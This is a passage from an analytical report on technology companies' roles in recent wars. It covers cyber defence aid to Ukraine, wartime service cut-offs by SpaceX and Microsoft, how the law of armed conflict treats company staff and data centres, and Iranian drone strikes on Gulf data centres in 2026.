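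But preparation left serious gaps, most obviously the government's dependence on servers in its own buildings. *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft 2022), another Carnegie study, draws on interviews with company representatives and British and Ukrainian officials. It concludes that years of training gave Ukraine a foundation but could not replace the extra people and tools that arrived after the invasion. Ukrainian officials told Beecroft that foreign help was vital because it let them respond to many more incidents than they could have alone. They were well placed to judge this, but they also had reason to praise companies whose help they still needed.

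#### Malware and missiles

Even successful cyber attacks mattered little compared with the physical war. In March 2022 an attack on Ukrtelecom, the state-owned telecommunications company, and the company's own emergency measures cut its connectivity by 85%, but it had mostly restored service by the next day. On 4 November President Zelensky said that 4.5 million people were without power after Russian missile and drone strikes, more than twice as many as the Industroyer2 malware was supposed to affect. Physical damage is also harder to repair, because engineers can't restore a destroyed transformer from a backup.

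Neither Ukraine nor any company stopped the Russian cyber attack most likely to have mattered militarily. As the invasion began, it disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army and police. Zhora first described "a really huge loss in communications", but later said the army used the network only as a backup. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv lost contact with their troops, which they blamed on Russian jamming. Bateman thinks the modem attack plausibly made the loss of contact worse.

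Some officials believe outsiders underrate Russia's cyber operations. Two NATO intelligence officials argued in April 2022 that they had been Russia's "biggest military success" of the war so far. The disagreement is partly about standards, because sceptics ask whether hackers paralysed Ukraine, while the other side points to any sign that they worked with the Russian army. The American research organisation CNA (2023) found no clear consensus among experts more than a year and a half into the war.

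Bateman rates the help from security companies, cloud migration and Starlink as highly important. But he argues that so many things worked against Russia that reversing one or two would probably not have made its cyber operations much more useful to its army. His argument is convincing, and it separates the companies' effect on Ukraine's networks from their effect on the fighting, which company reports tend to combine. Without the companies, more ministries and businesses would very probably have lost their data, and the blackout planned for April 2022 might have happened, but there is little evidence that the front line would have been in a different place.

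### What the attack on Kyivstar shows

On 12 December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million subscribers lost phone and internet service, some for days, and air raid sirens stopped working in some places. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at the SBU, blamed Sandworm and told Reuters that the hackers had been in the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers.

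The Kyivstar attack weakens the view that Russia had already done its worst. Zhora said in April 2022 that Russian operations had probably reached their full potential, and in December 2022 Bateman still thought he was right. Beecroft was more cautious, warning in November 2022 that an attack on essential services might take many months to prepare and that Ukraine could suffer worse attacks once Russia had had that time. The hackers spent at least seven months inside Kyivstar, which fits his warning.

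Sharing networks helps when a missile destroys one company's tower, because phones can connect to another company's. It couldn't help after this attack, because a phone on another company's network still relies on its own operator's central systems to confirm who the customer is, and the hackers had destroyed those systems.

The Kyivstar attack does, however, support Bateman's argument about military value. Vitiuk said the attack had no great effect on the army, which used other means of communication. Kyivstar restored its services in little more than a week. The attack on the state registers a year later also severely disrupted civilian life and had no known effect on the fighting. Neither case proves that Western security companies failed, because it is unclear how much of either network they were monitoring.

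### Who paid for the help

As with the data transfers, the largest companies at first bore most of the cost. By June 2022 Microsoft had committed $239 million in money and technology, including $107 million in free technology for moving government systems to the cloud. In November it promised about $100 million more to keep its cloud services free through 2023. Microsoft probably spent less than these amounts, because software and spare computing capacity cost a company less to provide than it charges customers for them.

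Governments paid for some of the other work. Under a British programme, Ukrainian agencies gave tasks to commercial security firms and the Foreign Office paid. Beecroft compares this to disaster relief, in which a government finds and funds specialists without doing the work itself. USAID, the American aid agency, also paid security companies to help Ukraine. CDAC relied on volunteers and charitable grants.

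The companies' generosity is hard to separate from their self-interest. Beecroft's interviewees seemed sincerely committed to protecting civilians, and Ukraine needed the help. But Ukraine's move towards paying for these services in the ordinary way makes the years of free service look partly like a long product trial. According to DFRLab, the US government had no complete record in early 2023 of what American companies were giving, so even Ukraine's main ally could not easily plan for companies withdrawing their help.

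Chatham House thinks the biggest companies can absorb the cost of such help, but smaller ones may be unable to sustain it for years. It adds that any company that abandoned Ukraine during the war would damage its reputation. That risk gives Ukraine some protection, but it may also make other companies reluctant to start helping.

Governments have since organised the aid better, but they have not made it more certain. In December 2023 Ukraine and ten allies launched the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid. In July 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, ending one of the programme budgets that had paid for commercial help. Ukraine still needs that help, as APT28's phishing campaign of January 2026 showed.

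### Could companies do the same for Taiwan?

Beecroft's interviewees generally saw the defence of Ukraine as an exceptional response to unusual circumstances. Most Western companies had far less business to lose in Russia than they have in China. Chatham House warns that fear of losing their Chinese business could decide how companies respond if China attacked Taiwan. Palo Alto Networks was reportedly reluctant to name China in a single publication, which suggests that the concern is realistic, since defending Taiwan's ministries during a war would provoke Beijing far more than being named would.

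Taiwan would also be harder to supply than Ukraine. Equipment could reach Ukraine by road and train from friendly neighboring countries, but Taiwan is an island that China could blockade. Participants in Grossman and colleagues' workshop also noted that Russia had prepared badly, a mistake that China is unlikely to copy.

Companies could still help Taiwan. It is more technologically advanced than Ukraine was, and Bateman notes that China has carried out far fewer destructive cyber attacks than Russia, so its hackers might make mistakes in the first wave. Allied governments could also agree in advance on who would pay and which companies would take part, instead of improvising as they did in 2022. Companies did much of their work in Ukraine remotely and could defend Taiwanese networks the same way, but only while telemetry could leave the island and new signatures could reach it. Undersea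 cables carry nearly all of Taiwan's international internet traffic.

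## How companies cut off services in wartime, and who decides

Ukraine relied on companies that could withdraw their help. Chatham House warns that losing a major company could hurt Ukraine as much as losing a major government from its coalition of supporters. Companies have restricted or cut off customers in several recent conflicts, some by choice and some to comply with sanctions. In at least one case, the public still doesn't know who made the decision.

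### How a company turns off a service

The simplest method is to suspend an account, which locks the user out of any mail and files the company stores. Software on a customer's own computers usually keeps working, but the company can withhold updates, which leaves newly discovered flaws open to hackers. In 2022 Ukraine pressed technology companies to cut all ties with Russia. Microsoft kept serving Russian schools and hospitals because withholding updates and services could endanger "innocent civilians", according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022).

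A satellite internet company can cut off service more selectively. Each Starlink terminal, the dish that connects a user to the satellites, needs an account, and SpaceX knows where the terminal is, according to a network builder quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*. The company can therefore switch off every terminal in an area (*geofencing*) or every one moving above a certain speed. It can also keep a *whitelist* of approved terminals and disconnect the rest.

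Cutting off a whole country is much harder. In 2022 Cogent and Lumen, which carry internet traffic between networks, stopped serving Russia. The Tony Blair Institute found that Russian operators looked for other routes and the country stayed online, but the resulting congestion affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

Companies usually justify a cut-off by saying that the customer broke the terms of service or that sanctions require it. The company writes the terms of service and is the first to interpret them. Sanctions are government bans on business with named people or organisations. A company can be prosecuted for reading sanctions too narrowly, but it usually risks no more than angering a customer if it reads them too broadly.

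### Starlink near Kherson and Crimea

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing in the southern Kherson region when their Starlink terminals stopped working. Drones stopped sending video, and artillery crews who used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in Kherson and other areas, and staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

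Reuters relied on three unnamed people who knew of the order. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The three people believed that Musk feared a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Some American officials had the same fear and had been talking to Musk for weeks, but Reuters does not report that any government ordered the shutdown. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon in a panic got few explanations.

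Before the Reuters investigation, Chatham House suggested another possible reason for outages that autumn. Ukrainian troops may have moved outside the area where Starlink worked, and SpaceX may have set the boundary to stop Russians from using captured terminals. Reuters' sources contradict this, saying coverage had extended to Ukraine's pre-invasion border until Musk gave the order. Their account is more specific and probably closer to the truth, but it doesn't establish how long the outage lasted. One Ukrainian specialist remembered several hours and another several days.

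Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage in Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to switch it on. Isaacson then conceded that his account was flawed, though some later articles still repeat it.

SpaceX imposed further limits in early 2023. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it, but she did not describe those steps. Ukraine has since fitted Starlink antennas to attack drones, so SpaceX either relaxed these limits or did not enforce them.

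If Reuters is right about Kherson, Musk's order was quasi-sovereign. It cut an army's communications during an offensive, no government is known to have directed it, and none reversed it in time to help the troops at Beryslav. The refusal over Crimea is harder to call quasi-sovereign, because a company doesn't normally owe a customer a service it has never provided.

### Cutting off Russian users of Starlink

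SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops were using it. Middlemen imported terminals through other countries and registered them under false owners. At the end of 2025 Russian forces began attaching terminals to long-range drones, which seems to have finally prompted Ukraine and SpaceX to act, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Geofencing could not solve the problem because Russian and Ukrainian positions are often so close together that switching off an area would cut off both armies. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Within four days, terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour stopped working, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). The speed limit stopped the drones without anyone having to identify their owners. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine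 launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reports that Ukraine's cabinet ordered a whitelist on 2 February. Soldiers registered their terminals through a military computer system and civilians through public service centres.

Russian troops reported mass disruption on 5 February. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* adds that some Ukrainian units also had problems because they hadn't registered in time.

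The cut-off's effect on the fighting is harder to establish. Ukraine's army counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But 1 February was unusually violent, since the daily average for January and February was about 180, and the number fell before Russian troops reported the mass disruption. Ukrainian forces also retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one count, or 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials credited the shutdown, although Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. The evidence of an effect on long-range drones is better. Rubikon, a Russian drone centre that had regularly published videos of strikes far behind the front, stopped posting them at the start of February.

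Russian soldiers soon looked for ways around the whitelist. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and a Ukrainian government body said that Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals too. A Ukrainian hacker group offered fake registrations on Telegram and, by its own account, collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

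Ukraine set the rule for Starlink terminals on its own territory and SpaceX carried it out, so SpaceX was not making a quasi-sovereign decision. Ukraine still needed the company's agreement, and an effective block on Russian use came about two years after the first reports of it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The collection held as much as 8,000 terabytes, about four-fifths as much data as Amazon says it helped Ukraine move abroad. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

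Microsoft (2025) had reported in May that a review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The company ordered a second review after the Guardian article. Both reviews were limited because Microsoft cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and in the second it also chose not to open the ministry's files. The investigators instead looked at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get.

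Smith presented the decision as the company's own and based it on terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. "Microsoft is not a government or a country", he told staff. Employees and investors had been pressing the company to act. Legal caution may also have contributed. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* says Microsoft was thought to fear legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where the servers were.

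The cut-off probably had little practical effect, because the slow review gave Unit 8200 time to move the recordings. The unit seems to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before the cut-off, and planned to put them in Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian text in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper.

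Microsoft did not reverse the decision. Its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that the findings had not changed and that the ministry had been able to argue its case. The company still sells the ministry other cloud and AI services. Access Now complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended, so outsiders cannot check how much the unit lost.

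Microsoft denied tools to an Israeli intelligence service with no known order from the US government. But Israel could replace those tools quickly, so Microsoft had much less power over Israel than SpaceX had over troops near Kherson.

### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan, and violators can face up to twenty years in prison. By May Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and was using Proton, a Swiss provider.

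There are several accounts of who disconnected him:

- Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled the address, as Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reported for the Associated Press.
- Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process" that led to the disconnection, and that it never suspended services to the court itself.
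- Microsoft reportedly also said that the court had moved Khan to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*.
- The New York Times reported that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies (Satariano and Smialek, 2025).
- In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Microsoft described the response to the sanctions as the court's decision, "not Microsoft's". It later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

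Some of these statements are compatible, because Microsoft's denial is about the court as an institution and the staff were complaining about one man's account. It is unclear who made the final decision and whether the court had any real alternative. If Microsoft's lawyers had told the court that the company could no longer serve Khan, the court might itself have removed him from the service without wanting to.

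The pressure came from the US government, regardless of who closed the account. Microsoft's role was therefore not quasi-sovereign, even though it affected an international court that the United States does not control.

### The Indian refinery

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned it, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended Nayara's access to email, the Teams messaging service and other products. Nayara said that it could not reach its own data, though it had fully paid for its licences. It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions (quoted in WorldECR, *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025).

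Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice of the case on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at ten o'clock on Wednesday morning, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The court closed the case and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred, so no judge decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

The refinery cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions evidently harmed the refinery more by disrupting its shipping than by interrupting its email.

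### Choice, compulsion and caution

A company cuts off a service by choice when it knows it could lawfully continue, and under compulsion when a government forbids it to continue. In an intermediate case, the law is unclear and the company stops as a precaution.

| Cut-off | Who decided | Ground | How fast | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters' sources; SpaceX disputes the report | Reportedly fear of nuclear escalation | Without warning | Yes, after hours or days |
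| Russian use of Starlink, 2026 | Ukraine's cabinet, with SpaceX | Unauthorised military use | Nine days from the train attack to mass disruption | No, but some users evaded it |
| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Terms of service | Seven weeks after the Guardian article | No |
| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Disputed between Microsoft and the court | US sanctions | Within about three months of the sanctions | No known restoration |
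| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Within ten days of the sanctions | Yes, two days after the court's notice |

Microsoft seems to have suspended Nayara's service out of caution. It restored the service while the EU sanctions were still in force, which suggests that the sanctions had never clearly required the suspension. Or Microsoft may have restored it because it had come to see an Indian court as the more immediate risk. Microsoft's home government had no known part in either decision.

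A customer abroad often can't tell these causes apart, partly because they look the same from the outside. Ukrainian soldiers who lost their Starlink connection in 2022 couldn't tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX. In July 2025 a software fault disabled Starlink worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front.

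Sanctions law adds to the uncertainty. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court says in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) that her colleagues ask themselves every day what "providing services" means. If specialists can't tell what the law requires, a customer has little chance of showing that a company went further than it had to. The company also has a reason to say that the law left it no choice, or that the customer agreed, because either claim helps it avoid blame.

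Companies rarely publish the evidence that would settle the matter. Microsoft says customer confidentiality prevents it from discussing particular cases. Even governments may have to take its word. In June 2025 a member of Britain's House of Lords asked what Khan's case meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products. Ministers replied in July that Microsoft had "strongly denied" blocking him and that it would be inappropriate to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

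Informal influence is even harder to detect. Musk reportedly ordered the Kherson shutdown soon after American officials told him that Russia might use nuclear weapons. Their warning was not an order, but a Ukrainian officer could reasonably wonder how much it influenced his decision.

### Contracts, promises and local suppliers

A government can protect itself by paying for the service and writing the conditions into a contract. In mid-2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, an arrangement the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million. The terms are secret, so it is unclear whether SpaceX can still restrict coverage during a battle. Poland also pays the subscriptions for about 25,000 terminals. But even a very large customer may not feel secure. During a feud with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts into orbit.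 He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already looked into whether it amounted to notice of termination.

Israel obtained stronger terms in Project Nimbus, a 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The companies cannot suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service, according to Guardian reporting summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. The ban on suspension helps to explain why Unit 8200 would have wanted to move its data to Amazon. Such a clause removes a company's power to decide whether to cut off a customer, and with it a possible check on abuse, but an American company must still comply with American sanctions. Governments and AI developers now have similar disputes over the limits developers set on military use.

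Companies can also promise to resist orders to cut off services. In April 2025 Microsoft said that it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would put this promise into its contracts with European governments. The promise has some value, since a government would have to defend its order in court. But a company normally has to obey while its case is pending, unless a judge suspends the order. The promise also does not cover a cut-off that the company chooses to make.

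Governments can also try to stop companies from doing more than sanctions require. Dutch ministers told parliament in December 2025 that they were talking to the ICC's suppliers for this reason. Such talks take little effort and might have helped Khan's colleagues, but they would not be much use if Washington sanctioned the whole court, as Trump was reportedly considering in September 2025.

Some European institutions are therefore moving to local suppliers. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. In early 2026 the court was still working with Microsoft, and it was unclear how far the change had progressed. Office programs are also easier to replace than the court's evidence systems. The prosecutor's staff manage evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a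 five-year contract signed in 2022, and store it with another American firm. Replacing these systems in the middle of investigations would be slow and risky.

Keeping data in Europe does not protect customers from losing service if an American company runs the data centre. When a British MP asked in February 2026 whether the country should worry about its dependence on Microsoft, the company's representative answered that its infrastructure in Britain "is not on wheels", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). That is true, but Microsoft could still switch off Unit 8200's services even though the unit's recordings were in the Netherlands. A European supplier would be less exposed to American sanctions but would have to obey European ones, so it would not protect a customer like Nayara.

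Satellite internet has even fewer substitutes. In mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its most advanced competitor, the European service OneWeb, had about 650. Taiwan is developing its own network, partly because its officials worry about Musk's business interests in China. Poland uses several providers despite the higher cost. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that in wartime a country wants "duplicated systems" so that it can keep working when one fails.

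## How the law of armed conflict treats technology companies

Amazon and Microsoft took one side in a war by helping Ukraine. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines whether the other side may attack a company for taking sides. It treats a technology company's employees as civilians and its buildings, cables and servers as civilian objects, so armies may not deliberately attack them.

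A technology company's employees and data centres can both lose their protection from attack. An employee loses it through *direct participation in hostilities*, which means conduct that makes a civilian a lawful target for as long as it lasts. A data centre loses it by becoming a *military objective*. Either can lose protection while the other keeps it. An army may be allowed to bomb a data centre whose technicians are still protected civilians, but it must weigh the risk to them against the military gain.

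### The two legal tests

No treaty defines direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, published its own test in 2009. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, apply it to technology companies. An act has to meet all three of these criteria:

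- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm a warring party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the specific purpose of the act is to cause this harm so as to help one warring party at another's expense.

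A gang that hacks a power company during a war purely for money does not meet the third criterion, however much damage it does, and remains a matter for the police. Some states and scholars dispute parts of the test, but courts and military manuals often cite it.

Adult civilians do not break the law of armed conflict just by taking part in hostilities. But they lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution, so an enemy that captured a company's engineer could try the engineer under its own hacking laws.

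A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a two-part test for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the test binds them as customary law, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis on the American law site Just Security.

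Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. An attacker that is unsure whether a person or object is civilian must generally presume civilian status.

### Four kinds of company work

The table gives the most likely result for four services that a company might provide to a country at war.

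| Service | Staff | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting a tax register | Protected | Protected, unless the same building also serves the military |
| Removing malware from a ministry | Protected at a civilian ministry, disputed at a defence ministry | The same |
| Passing a hacker's location to an army | Probably lose protection if the army uses it for a particular attack | Protected, unless the army relies on them for its operations |
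| Running software that selects targets | Developers protected, operators probably not | Probably a military objective |

Taxes pay for armies, but that link to the war is much too remote to make a tax register's staff participants in it. Lawyers disagree more about whether such a link can make an object a lawful target. Under the US Defense Department's manual, an object's contribution to military action need not be "direct" or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association requires a close link between the object and the fighting. The study group's reading clearly protects the register. The manual leaves some room for argument, but the attacker would still have to show that erasing tax records would give it a definite advantage, which would be harder if there are copies elsewhere.

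Experts quoted in Zero Day's *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict* disagree about whether a company that removes malware is directly participating in the conflict. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to international law on cyber operations, thinks that a company may safely protect Ukrainian banks, but that defending military networks could give Russia grounds for an attack because it directly helps Ukraine to keep fighting. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, thinks that removing Russian malware is not direct participation because it falls short of an attack.

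Gill's standard seems stricter than the ICRC's, under which an act can reach the threshold of harm just by hampering military operations. Greipl and colleagues conclude that sharing threat intelligence to defend civilian objects is not direct participation, but that sharing it to defend a military objective might be. Microsoft told Zero Day that it did only defensive work in Ukraine and therefore saw "no meaningful risk" of blurring the line between civilians and combatants. This reasoning is more reassuring for work defending a finance ministry than for work defending an army's command network, because defensive work can hamper an enemy's operations.

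The law is harder to apply to an electricity company like the one Sandworm attacked in April 2022. The enemy may regard the company's grid as a military objective, while its security staff may not know whether the intruder is a soldier or a criminal. If they do not know, it is difficult to say that they designed their work to harm one side in the war.

The case for direct participation is strongest when a company passes on a location. Greipl and colleagues give the example of supplying exact coordinates as an integral part of a particular attack. Gill takes a similar view of a company that knowingly provides coordinates for a strike like the one that sank the Russian warship Moskva in April 2022. He adds that the internet address of a Russian system could also count if Ukraine used it to attack that system. Merely reporting what Russian hackers are doing does not count. Indicators of compromise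 fall between these examples, because a ministry can use a server's address to block it and an army can use the same address to attack it. A company that publishes the address for all its customers has a good argument that it designed the act to protect them.

An analyst who participates directly in hostilities regains protection from attack when that participation ends. The end can be hard to identify if an operation takes effect only after a delay. Many experts would consider participation over once the person no longer controls the operation.

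Writing software that selects targets is most comparable to manufacturing weapons. Making and selling weapons is not direct participation in hostilities, and Greipl and colleagues extend this rule to people who develop and sell malware. It should also cover programmers who write targeting software. An engineer who runs the software during an operation and sends the results to the army has a much weaker claim to civilian protection, because this work may be an integral part of a particular attack.

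A data centre is more likely to be a lawful target than most of the people in it. Just Security says that powering military AI systems is "self-evidently" an effective contribution to military action. But the military must be using the building or planning to use it. The fact that a developer trained a model there before the war does not justify an attack.

### Buildings with military and civilian customers

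One data centre may hold both an army's intelligence files and a hospital's records. Under the prevailing view, military use can turn the whole building into a military objective. Lawyers disagree about how much weight an attacker must then give to damage to the civilian servers inside.

When a military shares a data centre with civilian customers, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts separately in judging whether an attack is excessive, at least if the attacker can't hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count that damage as civilian harm. It also expects the attacker to consider narrower methods, which Just Security suggests could include a cyber operation against only the military's servers. A physical attack can do a lot of damage to other customers. In 2021, an accidental fire at a French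 data centre took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

Even under the ICRC's view, online services have limited protection. Inconvenience doesn't count as civilian harm, so an attacker could normally ignore the failure of a banking app, though it would have to count a foreseeable loss of medical services that injured patients. But outsiders can rarely find out which services a data centre hosts, so an attacker could plausibly say it had not foreseen the harm.

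### Whether a company can cost its country its neutrality

A neutral state may not give military help to either side in a war. This rule binds governments, not companies, so Microsoft cannot break it. Schmitt argues that the United States could violate the rule by letting a company use American territory to help Ukraine's war effort.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war, a neutral state does not have to stop private exports of arms, or prevent warring parties from using privately owned telegraph cables on its territory. Hosting data for a warring party seems closer to renting out a cable than to joining the fighting. These rules are harder to apply to a company in a neutral country that actively defends a warring party's military networks.

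Some governments also rely on *qualified neutrality*, the idea that a neutral state may arm the victim of aggression as long as it stays out of the fighting. Zero Day explains that the UN Security Council would generally have to identify the aggressor first, and Russia can veto that decision. Supporters of qualified neutrality consider it sufficient that the General Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine six days after it began.

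The question of neutrality has little practical importance for the United States, because it was sending Ukraine rocket launchers itself. It matters more to a government that wants to stay neutral while its companies help one side. Even if a state breaches its neutrality, the side harmed by the breach does not automatically gain the right to bomb a data centre there, because the UN Charter restricts the use of force. Schmitt notes that Russia, as the aggressor, would struggle to claim self-defence.

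### When a state answers for a company

A state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts disagree about how much control this takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice required *effective control* over the particular act. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted *overall control*, under which a state helps plan and supervise a group's operations without directing each one. The ICRC prefers this looser test for organised armed groups. A technology company is not normally an armed group, so the stricter test probably applies.

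Under either test, a state does not become responsible for a company's actions just by paying or equipping it. Britain did not become responsible for security firms' work in Ukraine by funding it, though Ukraine could be responsible for any task it specifically ordered. The United States would almost certainly be responsible for operations that its officials approve under the August 2026 memorandum.

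If Musk ordered the Starlink shutdown near Kherson on his own, probably no state was responsible for it. States tend not to be responsible for companies' quasi-sovereign decisions, because they haven't ordered them. States must take feasible steps to prevent civilians under their authority from violating the law of armed conflict, but a company doesn't violate that law merely by ending an army's internet service.

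### What Russia has threatened

In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, told a UN committee that the "quasi-civilian" commercial satellites the United States and its allies were using to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

Russia's claim that commercial satellites can be lawful targets has some legal basis. A satellite that carries video from Ukrainian attack drones probably meets the first requirement, an effective contribution to military action. Russia would find it harder to show the second, a definite military advantage, from destroying one Starlink satellite among thousands. A wish to retaliate meets neither requirement. There is no public evidence that Russia has physically attacked a commercial satellite, but it has used other methods, such as the hack that disabled Viasat's modems.

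Russia also seems not to have physically attacked the data centres of Ukraine's foreign helpers. In late 2022 the head of Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company that was helping Ukraine, told Zero Day that Russia would target many weapons makers before his firm. That was a reasonable guess about Russia, but Iran chose its targets differently.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

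The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites there and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

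Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy, according to Fortune (2026). This is a very weak legal justification, because an attacker has to establish a building's role before striking it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also cited Amazon's support for the US military. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, and Fortune reports that the military used them to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. But a company's contract with an army doesn't make all of its buildings military objectives.

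It is still unclear whether any military was using the buildings that Iran hit. DefenseScoop, an American defence news site, asked Amazon and got no direct answer. Pentagon contractors normally have to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, according to Just Security. AI processing is a more likely use than storage, according to the same source, because computers close to the fighting respond faster. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also finds that the public record doesn't establish that the strikes were lawful. If no military was using the buildings or about to use them, the strikes were illegal.

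Iran then threatened other companies. It labelled facilities of Microsoft, Google and others "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, accused American technology and AI firms of helping to track assassination targets, and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. They threatened to hit one company facility for every assassination in Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The list included the bank JP Morgan and the carmaker Tesla, but not Amazon. The law requires an attacker to assess each building separately, and neither naming a company nor warning its employees to leave makes its offices military objectives.

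Outsiders have confirmed only some of the later attacks:

- On 1 April an Iranian strike set a company's facility in Bahrain on fire, according to the country's interior ministry. Tom's Hardware identifies the company as reportedly Batelco, a telecommunications firm that hosts equipment for Amazon.
- On 2 April the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). UAE officials had not confirmed a hit in Dubai.
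- In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with missiles. Amazon's service status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

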